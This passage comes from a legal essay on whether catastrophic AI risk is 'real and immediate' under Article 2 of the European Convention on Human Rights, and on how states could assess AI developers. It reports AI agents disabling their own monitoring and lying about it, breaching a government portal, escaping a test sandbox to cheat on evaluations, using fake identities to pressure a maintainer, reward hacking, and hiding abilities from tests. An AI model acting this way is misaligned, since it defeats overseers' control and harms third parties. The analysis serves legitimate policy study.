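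That finding is dated, however, because Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence published before December 2025. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). One agent had breached an Australian government health data portal, though the country's prime minister called the direct effects minor. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) described two further cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of these agents then falsely denied doing so, and OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

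These cases matter because they happened outside a staged experiment. Because the company itself disclosed them, they show that such failures occur but not how often. A rising number of published cases could mean that agents are failing more, that more agents are in use, or that the company is disclosing more. Weakening a monitor, though alarming, is not in itself an attack on anyone's life.

The most worrying forecast came from Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI systems with human feedback. According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026), he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The reward hacking that Bengio and colleagues describe is evidence for part of this, but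 the step from gaming a test to taking over is Christiano's own judgement.

His warning helps a claimant because it gives a period over which to judge the risk, which most warnings about extinction do not. A government that has heard it from such a person also cannot easily claim it did not know of the danger. But he says only that the risk is "high" and gives no figure, and one expert's forecast does not settle a question on which other experts disagree. Article 2 also requires a risk to life, and a takeover would not necessarily cause mass death.

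### The evidence of 2026 on biological weapons

The evidence on weapons is more concrete. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In one study, which Bengio and colleagues cite, an OpenAI model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures.

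Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, a lower one for help with existing weapons and a higher one for new kinds of weapon. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

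Developers use a threshold of this kind to decide which safeguards to apply. It is a company's judgement about what its model can do, not an estimate of how likely anyone is to die. A developer may sensibly treat a model as dangerous because it cannot prove otherwise, but that does not show a real risk. Still, a government that knows a model has reached the lower threshold can hardly dismiss the danger as imaginary.

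Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such abilities help people in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

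Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect. The true success rate with AI could plausibly have been anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. The AI group did get further. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded with AI than without it. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their range included no benefit.

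The trial shows that a model can score highly on a written test without being able to turn a novice into a competent virologist. It is good evidence against treating mid-2025 models as an immediate risk through novices acting alone. It does not show that Claude Opus 5.5, which came out more than a year after the trial began, poses no such risk, and it did not test how much AI can help a trained biologist.

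Five novices in the group without AI succeeded with just the internet and a well-equipped laboratory, so withdrawing a model would remove only the part of the danger that the model adds.

### Three cases under each definition

In the first case, a government has credible warnings that within a few years companies may build an AI system that escapes control and kills everyone. No existing system could do this.

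In the second case, the model is already on sale. Reliable tests show that it gives people with basic laboratory training real help in making a weapon that could kill thousands. The authorities don't know of anyone planning to make one.

In the third case, one company's agents cause a series of incidents over six months. They first ignore instructions to stop, then disable their monitoring, and finally break into a hospital's network and interrupt life-support equipment. Staff narrowly save the patients, and the company keeps using agents trained in the same way.

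The table applies the four working definitions of "immediate" to these cases, and then the combined definition, which requires an existing source, a substantial chance of death within a stated period, and a real disadvantage to waiting.

| Definition of "immediate" | Extinction from a future system | Released model that helps with a weapon | Increasingly serious agent incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
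| Harm is about to happen | No | No, unless someone is close to an attack | Only if another deadly incident is expected very soon |
| Present and continuing | Probably not, because the dangerous system does not exist yet | Yes, if the chance of an attack is real | Yes, while the company keeps using the agents |
| Escalating pattern | No, because growing ability is not a pattern of growing harm | No, because nothing is escalating | Yes, if a court extends *Kurt* beyond domestic violence |
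| Action needed now | Arguably, if safeguards would take years to build | Yes, if withdrawing the model or another measure would help | Yes, because suspending the agents would help at once |
| Combined definition | Not on present evidence | Yes, if an attack is likely enough in the period | Yes, if the evidence points to a substantial chance of deaths |

The extinction case depends on what counts as the source of the risk. If the source is the finished system, the risk has not yet arisen. A claimant could reply that the source is the company's development programme, much as a man building a bomb is dangerous before the bomb works. The comparison is fair if the evidence shows that the programme is heading towards a system that could cause extinction, but experts dispute this.

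The "act now" definition suits the extinction case best. If effective supervision takes three years to set up and the dangerous system may arrive in three years, a government that waits for clearer signs may act too late. But the definition covers only when to act on a risk, so the claimant must still prove that the risk is real.

In the weapon case, the chance of an attack depends on how many people try and how often they succeed. Suppose ten people a year make a serious attempt, and each has a 1% chance of success with the model and 0.5% without it. The chance of at least one successful attack in a year is then about 9.6% with the model (1 − 0.99^10) and about 4.9% without it. Withdrawing the model would leave about half the danger in place but would still be well worth doing.

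Those figures also show a problem with the combined definition. If officials could review the model and withdraw it within five weeks, the risk over that period is only about 1%, which a court might not call substantial. But the risk would be the same in each later five-week period, so the model could stay on sale for years without ever counting as an immediate risk. The period should therefore be at least as long as the authorities actually intend to leave the danger in place. If they have no plan to act, a court should look at the risk over a year or more.

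A company can block a model it hosts, but if the weights are public, it cannot take back the copies people have downloaded. The authorities would then need another measure, such as requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. If no available measure would help, the risk may still be present and continuing, but it does not meet the "act now" or combined definitions.

The agent case is closest to *Kurt*. The incidents have a common source, they are getting worse, and the last one nearly killed someone. The authorities do not need to know which hospital will be affected next, or when. Extending *Kurt* would also be easiest to defend here, because the specific evidence of escalation could make up for the lack of general research.

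Even so, the evidence in that case shows an immediate risk that patients will die if an agent interferes with hospital equipment again, but not that the agents are about to kill millions, let alone cause extinction. That may matter less than it seems, since suspending the agents to protect patients would also reduce any larger danger they pose.

The incidents OpenAI has published are weaker evidence than this invented series. They include real breaches and weakened monitoring, but they do not establish a steady progression towards killing. A claimant relying on them today would have a good argument that the authorities should investigate, but a much less certain argument that a life is at immediate risk.

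The outcome also depends on the court. The weapon case would do best before a British court, where "present and continuing" is the accepted definition. The agent case would have a better chance in Strasbourg than the other two because it comes closest to the escalation that the Grand Chamber relied on.

### The other conditions of the Osman test

A claimant who proves that an AI risk is immediate must still satisfy the rest of the Osman test:

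- The authorities must have known of the risk, or had good reason to know, although the developer may hold the most important evidence.
- The risk must be real, which is harder to show for extinction than for a weapon that people already know how to make.
- Nobody can name the victims of a future catastrophe, so the claimant would have to rely on the cases about dangers to the public at large.
- The test concerns the criminal acts of a third party, and a system that escapes its developer's control may kill people without anyone having committed a crime.
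- The measures must be within the state's powers, and a European government may have little control over a developer in the United States beyond restricting the use of its models at home.
- Those measures must have a real prospect of changing the outcome, which is doubtful if the same system remains available in other countries.
- The duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden, so a court would consider what people would lose if the state withdrew a system that many of them use every day.

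## How a state could assess AI risk for itself

The companies that build advanced AI systems hold most of the evidence about what those systems can do. A government that relies entirely on what they say is much like police who rely entirely on a victim's account of her danger. In *Kurt* the Court required the police to make their own assessment, which had to be autonomous, proactive and comprehensive.

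No Strasbourg judgment has applied that duty to AI. Arnfinn Bårdsen, a judge of the Court, writes in *AI and Human Rights at the European Court of Human Rights* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that none of the Court's key judgments on technology concerns AI as such. He expects AI cases to reach the Court only after states have applied their own rules, so he thinks states must take the lead.

### Why a developer's word is not enough

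A victim of domestic violence may understate her danger out of fear or dependence, so the European Court of Human Rights did not let the police rely on her account alone. A developer also has reason to understate a danger, because disclosing it could delay a product, worry investors or invite regulation.

In this respect a developer is more like the suspect than the victim. E. also had an interest in keeping the authorities away, and the dissenters in *Kurt* thought the authorities had trusted his calm manner too much. The case for an independent assessment is stronger with AI than it was in *Kurt*, because a company may not want officials to understand the danger, whereas Ms Kurt did, even if fear could have distorted what she told the police.

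But companies don't always gain by playing a danger down. A system that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful, and strict rules may hurt a company's smaller competitors more than the company itself. A developer's staff would also die in a global catastrophe. So officials should not assume that the danger is always greater than the company admits.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is an example of a small understatement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with a private one that the company showed to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure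 could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may well have been true, but anyone who read only that version would have been more reassured than the company was.

A developer's own tests are a sensible starting point, as the victim's view was in *Kurt*. The company's engineers know the system best, and an admission of danger against the company's own interest is strong evidence. But officials need expertise to go further. In paragraph 172, the Court stressed regular training for the authorities who assess domestic violence, and a ministry without AI specialists could hardly question a developer's account.

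### What could count as notice

The duty to assess in *Kurt* followed a complaint that identified who was dangerous, to whom, and what he had done. Nobody makes a complaint like that about an AI catastrophe, so a reasonable substitute would be information that identifies a system, a developer or a training method and gives some reason to think it could cause deaths. General warnings about human extinction do not meet that standard, though they are a good reason to create a body that can assess more specific ones.

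A developer's own disclosure can give a state notice of a risk to life. When Anthropic treated a model as having reached its lower threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, it identified both the system and the way people might die. An incident can also serve as notice. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment in July 2026. They used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. Although this was not an attack on anyone's life, a government that learnt of it would have good reason to ask what else those models could reach.

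A state could also draw on outside evaluators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are a good reason for somebody to examine the data, though they are poor evidence of an immediate risk to life.

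The EU's AI Act provides something closer to a formal complaint by letting a panel of independent scientists send the European Commission a "qualified alert" about a model. *Article 92*, as reproduced by the European Commission, mentions such an alert as a particular reason for the Commission to investigate.

Notice does not have to show that the danger is likely, because even a small suspicion can justify a test. Suppose officials think there is a 3% chance that a model could guide an untrained person through making a deadly weapon. They have a test that detects this ability 90% of the time when the model has it, and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it does not. By Bayes' rule, a positive result raises the probability to:

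(0.03 × 0.9) / (0.03 × 0.9 + 0.97 × 0.1) ≈ 22%

A 3% suspicion might not justify withdrawing the model, but the government would learn a great deal from the test whatever the result. A negative result would lower the suspicion to about 0.3%.

The state would learn less from the test if the model could recognise it and hide its ability. If the test then detected the ability only half the time, a negative result would still leave a probability of about 1.7% that the model had it, five times the earlier figure. Officials who have reason to suspect that a model is hiding its ability also need other evidence, such as records of how it behaves in real use.

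### Late notice in the Medicare breach

The breach of Australia's Medicare portal illustrates how slowly a warning can reach the people able to assess it. The Convention does not bind Australia, and there is no sign that the breach endangered anyone's life.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. This happened early on 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June in the United States).

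OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed an inbox for public reports of security flaws. The company wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. Services Australia noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

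Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days between the breach and the email that told the government about it. OpenAI had not found the breach for up to 55 of those days, and for at least 29 it knew but did not tell the government. The company said it had wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026) reports the prime minister's criticism of the delay.

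Each delay has a different remedy. The first might have been shorter with better monitoring by the company or by the agency whose server the agent entered. A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened the second. The government was responsible for the nine days after that. According to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September.

If a Convention state received such an email about a deadly danger, it could not safely argue that its AI specialists had never seen the email. In *N.D. v Switzerland* the Court considered what the authorities knew collectively, and in paragraph 180 of *Kurt* it had emphasised sharing information quickly. It is harder to say what the state ought to have known before the email, because an agency cannot search a foreign company's training records as it can check its own servers for intruders.

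The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A company could still argue, as OpenAI in effect did, that it needed time to investigate before reporting. Requiring a preliminary report within a fixed number of days would weaken that argument.

### What METR could and could not see at Anthropic

Governments and outside evaluators often need a developer's consent to get access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR access like that of its employees. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some information was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

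METR had previously worked on weaker terms. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the evaluators did not change their conclusions.

The newer review was much more extensive. It took the equivalent of 2.5 full-time evaluators eleven weeks between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they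 would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

METR was independent in important respects. It took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models, and Brinsa notes that it kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access, a constraint that police investigating a suspect do not face.

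METR's ability to seek information was more limited. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. METR relied on records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

The review also wasn't comprehensive in the sense of *Kurt*, because METR was studying the speed of progress rather than the danger to life. Faster progress gives a government less time to prepare, but it doesn't show how likely a system is to kill anyone.

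METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, since helping competitors move faster could increase the danger. But a company would also want to withhold such information for commercial reasons, and readers cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

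METR could see the redacted evidence, but no one else could. A government that adopted the published conclusion would therefore be relying on an evaluator instead of the developer, still without being able to check the evidence. A state can use outside experts, as police do, but its own officials should be able to read the full evidence and question the experts about it.

### What the European Commission can demand

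Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to obtain much of this without the developer's consent. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets it require documents and other information, with fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission's AI Office can also evaluate the models.

The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let inspectors ask for a model's source code and weights, the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. Inspectors can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what they do. Otherwise, the developer might learn what they were looking for. METR had no legal remedy when its requests failed. A developer that refuses the Commission, however, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according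 to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

The regulation also requires the Commission to consider an outside expert's independence before appointing them, including any ownership, staff or resources shared with a developer and any contract with one in at least the previous twelve months. The Commission would have to weigh METR's dealings with Anthropic, but these would not automatically disqualify METR. METR already gives the AI Office technical assistance.

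In an emergency the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, because of a "risk of serious damage" to health or safety. That wording doesn't require the damage to be close in time, so an undated risk could qualify. The Commission also needs preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the AI Act, but this may not be a large obstacle. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models must take measures against risks that include loss of human control, so a developer that fails to address such a risk is probably already breaking the law.

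The larger difficulty is that these powers belong to the Commission. The EU is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, and under Article 92 the AI Office "may" evaluate a model but does not have to. Countries outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye, cannot use the powers at all. An EU member state can and should pass on what it knows and press the Commission to act, because the Strasbourg Court held in *Matthews v United Kingdom* (1999) that states remain responsible for securing Convention rights after they transfer powers to an international body.

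There is also a gap before release, because the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on models not yet on the market. It is debatable how far this prevents the Commission from examining a company's internal models, since some duties on developers cover a model's whole life. This matters because the agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal.

Staffing is a practical limit. According to Stan, the unit that uses these powers has 36 people. If each review took as many staff as METR's, the unit could run about fourteen at once, provided it did no other work. That would cover the leading developers, but METR's review addressed only one question about one company.

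### The Council of Europe's treaty and guidance

The Council of Europe opened its own AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe's *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter* explains that the treaty has a provision on identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States must do this in advance and, where appropriate, repeatedly throughout a system's life.

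The treaty binds only states that ratify it. It gives no inspector the right to enter a company, and leaves each state to decide how to address risks from private developers. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. An internal agent with internet access, like the one in the Medicare breach, could well fall within that exception and so be covered by the treaty.

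A state could use HUDERIA, optional guidance on assessing AI risk that the Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted in November 2024. Assessors first study the system and its setting to decide how much scrutiny it needs. They consult people whom it may affect, then rate each possible harm by its scale, the number of people exposed, how reversible it is, and its probability. Finally, they plan how to reduce the risks and repeat the process as circumstances change.

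Considering reversibility would be useful for assessing catastrophic AI risk, because extinction is permanent and developers cannot recall published weights. But the method works best for a particular use, such as software that helps a hospital choose patients. A general-purpose model has countless uses, and assessors cannot consult everyone it might affect.

To assess a danger to life, officials would need to add their own questions. They should ask what a model can do when someone removes its safeguards, what it tends to do without supervision, and which networks or laboratory equipment it can reach. They should also check whether past incidents have a common cause. As in *Kurt*, they should consider who is most exposed. If an agent can enter hospital networks, for example, patients on life support are in more danger than the general public.

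A checklist for AI risk would have weaker evidence behind it than GREVIO's list of warning signs. Researchers have linked signs such as strangulation to actual killings, whereas the items on an AI list would come mostly from laboratory tests and expert judgement. The checklist would help officials avoid missing a warning sign, but they could not infer from the number of signs that a death was likely.

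The Council of Europe's handbook on AI and human rights cites paragraph 115 of *Osman* for the view that states may have to take operational steps against "foreseeable risks". This part of the handbook does not include the words "real and immediate", because they come from the next paragraph of *Osman*. A claimant should not treat the omission as a relaxation of the test. The handbook does not bind the Court, and it says only that positive obligations "may require" states to assess AI risks "where necessary".

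The handbook also cites the Court's statement in *S. and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008) that a state claiming a pioneer role in new technology bears a special responsibility for striking the right balance. That case was about the police keeping people's DNA and fingerprints, so it is a better authority on a government's own use of AI than on its duty to inspect private developers.

The Framework Convention may matter more in Strasbourg than its weak enforcement suggests. In *Kurt*, the Court based the duty to assess partly on the Istanbul Convention's provision on assessing the risk of death, although that treaty did not yet bind Austria. The Court could use the AI treaty in a similar way. Bårdsen expects the judges to consider any emerging consensus in national, EU and international law, according to Verfassungsblog. The argument would be less direct than in *Kurt*, because the AI treaty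 covers risks to human rights in general, not the risk of death specifically.

### Government AI security institutes

Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced models. The best known is Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government created in 2023 without legal power to compel developers to cooperate, so its access has depended on agreements with companies.

Its staff can still test a system directly instead of reading about it. Bot Mutiny reports that during one of its tests, an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, invented false identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute's investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. The test revealed behaviour that officials would want to know about, but it also affected somebody who had not agreed to take part, so an assessment may need its own safeguards.

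An institute of this kind can supply the expertise that *Kurt* calls for, but unlike the police, it cannot compel a company to give it access. In paragraph 179, the Court required states to give the authorities a sufficient range of legal and practical measures. Although the Court was discussing measures to protect victims, a claimant could still argue that a state which relies on voluntary access has not given its experts the means to discover a danger.

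| Instrument or body | Legal force | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binds developers, with fines | Documents, code, weights and employee-level access | The Commission need not use its powers, and states do not hold them |
| Framework Convention on AI | Binds states that ratify it | Depends on national law | Exceptions for national security and most research |
| HUDERIA | None | None | Suits particular uses better than general-purpose models |
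| Council of Europe handbook | None | None | Does not specify when a state must assess a risk |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | No power to compel when created | By agreement, including direct testing | A developer can refuse |
| METR's review of Anthropic | Voluntary agreement | Internal data and interviews | Anthropic could decline requests and redact the published evidence |

### Recording and sharing the result

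Under *Kurt*, a state need only keep basic records of its assessment and share the result with the victim and others who can help protect her. An AI assessment could concern millions of potential victims, and some of its contents could help an attacker. A government that found a model useful for making a pathogen should not publish the instructions it had tested.

A state could keep a full confidential record and send the relevant parts to organisations that can act on them. A health ministry needs to know which disease to prepare for, and companies that make synthetic DNA need to know which orders to check. METR's approach is a reasonable minimum for public disclosure. Its agreement allowed it to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

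The Commission must also protect business secrets in its proceedings. Officials can still read the evidence, so this does not prevent a proper assessment. But a bereaved family might later struggle to find out what the officials had read, and without that it would be hard to prove what the authorities knew.

### Whether failing to assess can breach Article 2

A state probably would not breach Article 2 by failing to assess an AI system if a proper assessment would have found no real and immediate risk to life. In *Kurt*, the majority treated the lack of a risk assessment for the children as harmless for that reason. A court is unlikely to be stricter about AI, where it has not yet recognised a separate duty to assess.

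The harder case is when a state is warned of a risk but does not assess it. Suppose a developer tells a government that its new model may help untrained people make a deadly virus. Officials file the warning and order no tests. A year later, someone uses the model to kill hundreds of people, and the developer's internal records show that a month of testing would have revealed the danger.

The victims' families could rely on *Y and Others*, where the Court asked what the authorities would "likely" have realised if they had assessed the risk properly. The government would reply that the decisive evidence was in the company's files, and that the majority in *Kurt* judged the police on the information available to them.

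The families have a better answer in *Cannavacciuolo*, where the Court refused to let Italy use its own failure to investigate the pollution as proof that it had no duty to protect people from it. But the Italian authorities already knew about the hazard, so the families would have to show that the developer's warning was specific enough to give their government similar knowledge. They would also have to show that the government could have obtained the evidence, which would be easier if the law let it demand documents.

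If there has been no attack, a living claimant would also have to show that Article 2 applies to her. She may have a better claim under Article 8, which Romania violated in *Tătar* partly by failing to evaluate industrial risks seriously. But the hazard in that case was a known industrial process near the applicants' home. A person who fears a distant AI system would find it much harder to show that the danger affects her in particular.

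A failure to assess could contribute to a breach of Article 2 before anyone had shown the government an immediate risk, but a claimant would normally have to prove afterwards that a competent assessment would have found one. A government that received a warning, tested the model carefully and wrongly judged it safe would be in a much stronger position than one that received the same warning and did nothing. The operational duty is one of effort, and the first government's officials could produce a record of what they had tested and why they were reassured. The second government would have to argue, without any results of its own, that testing would have made no difference.
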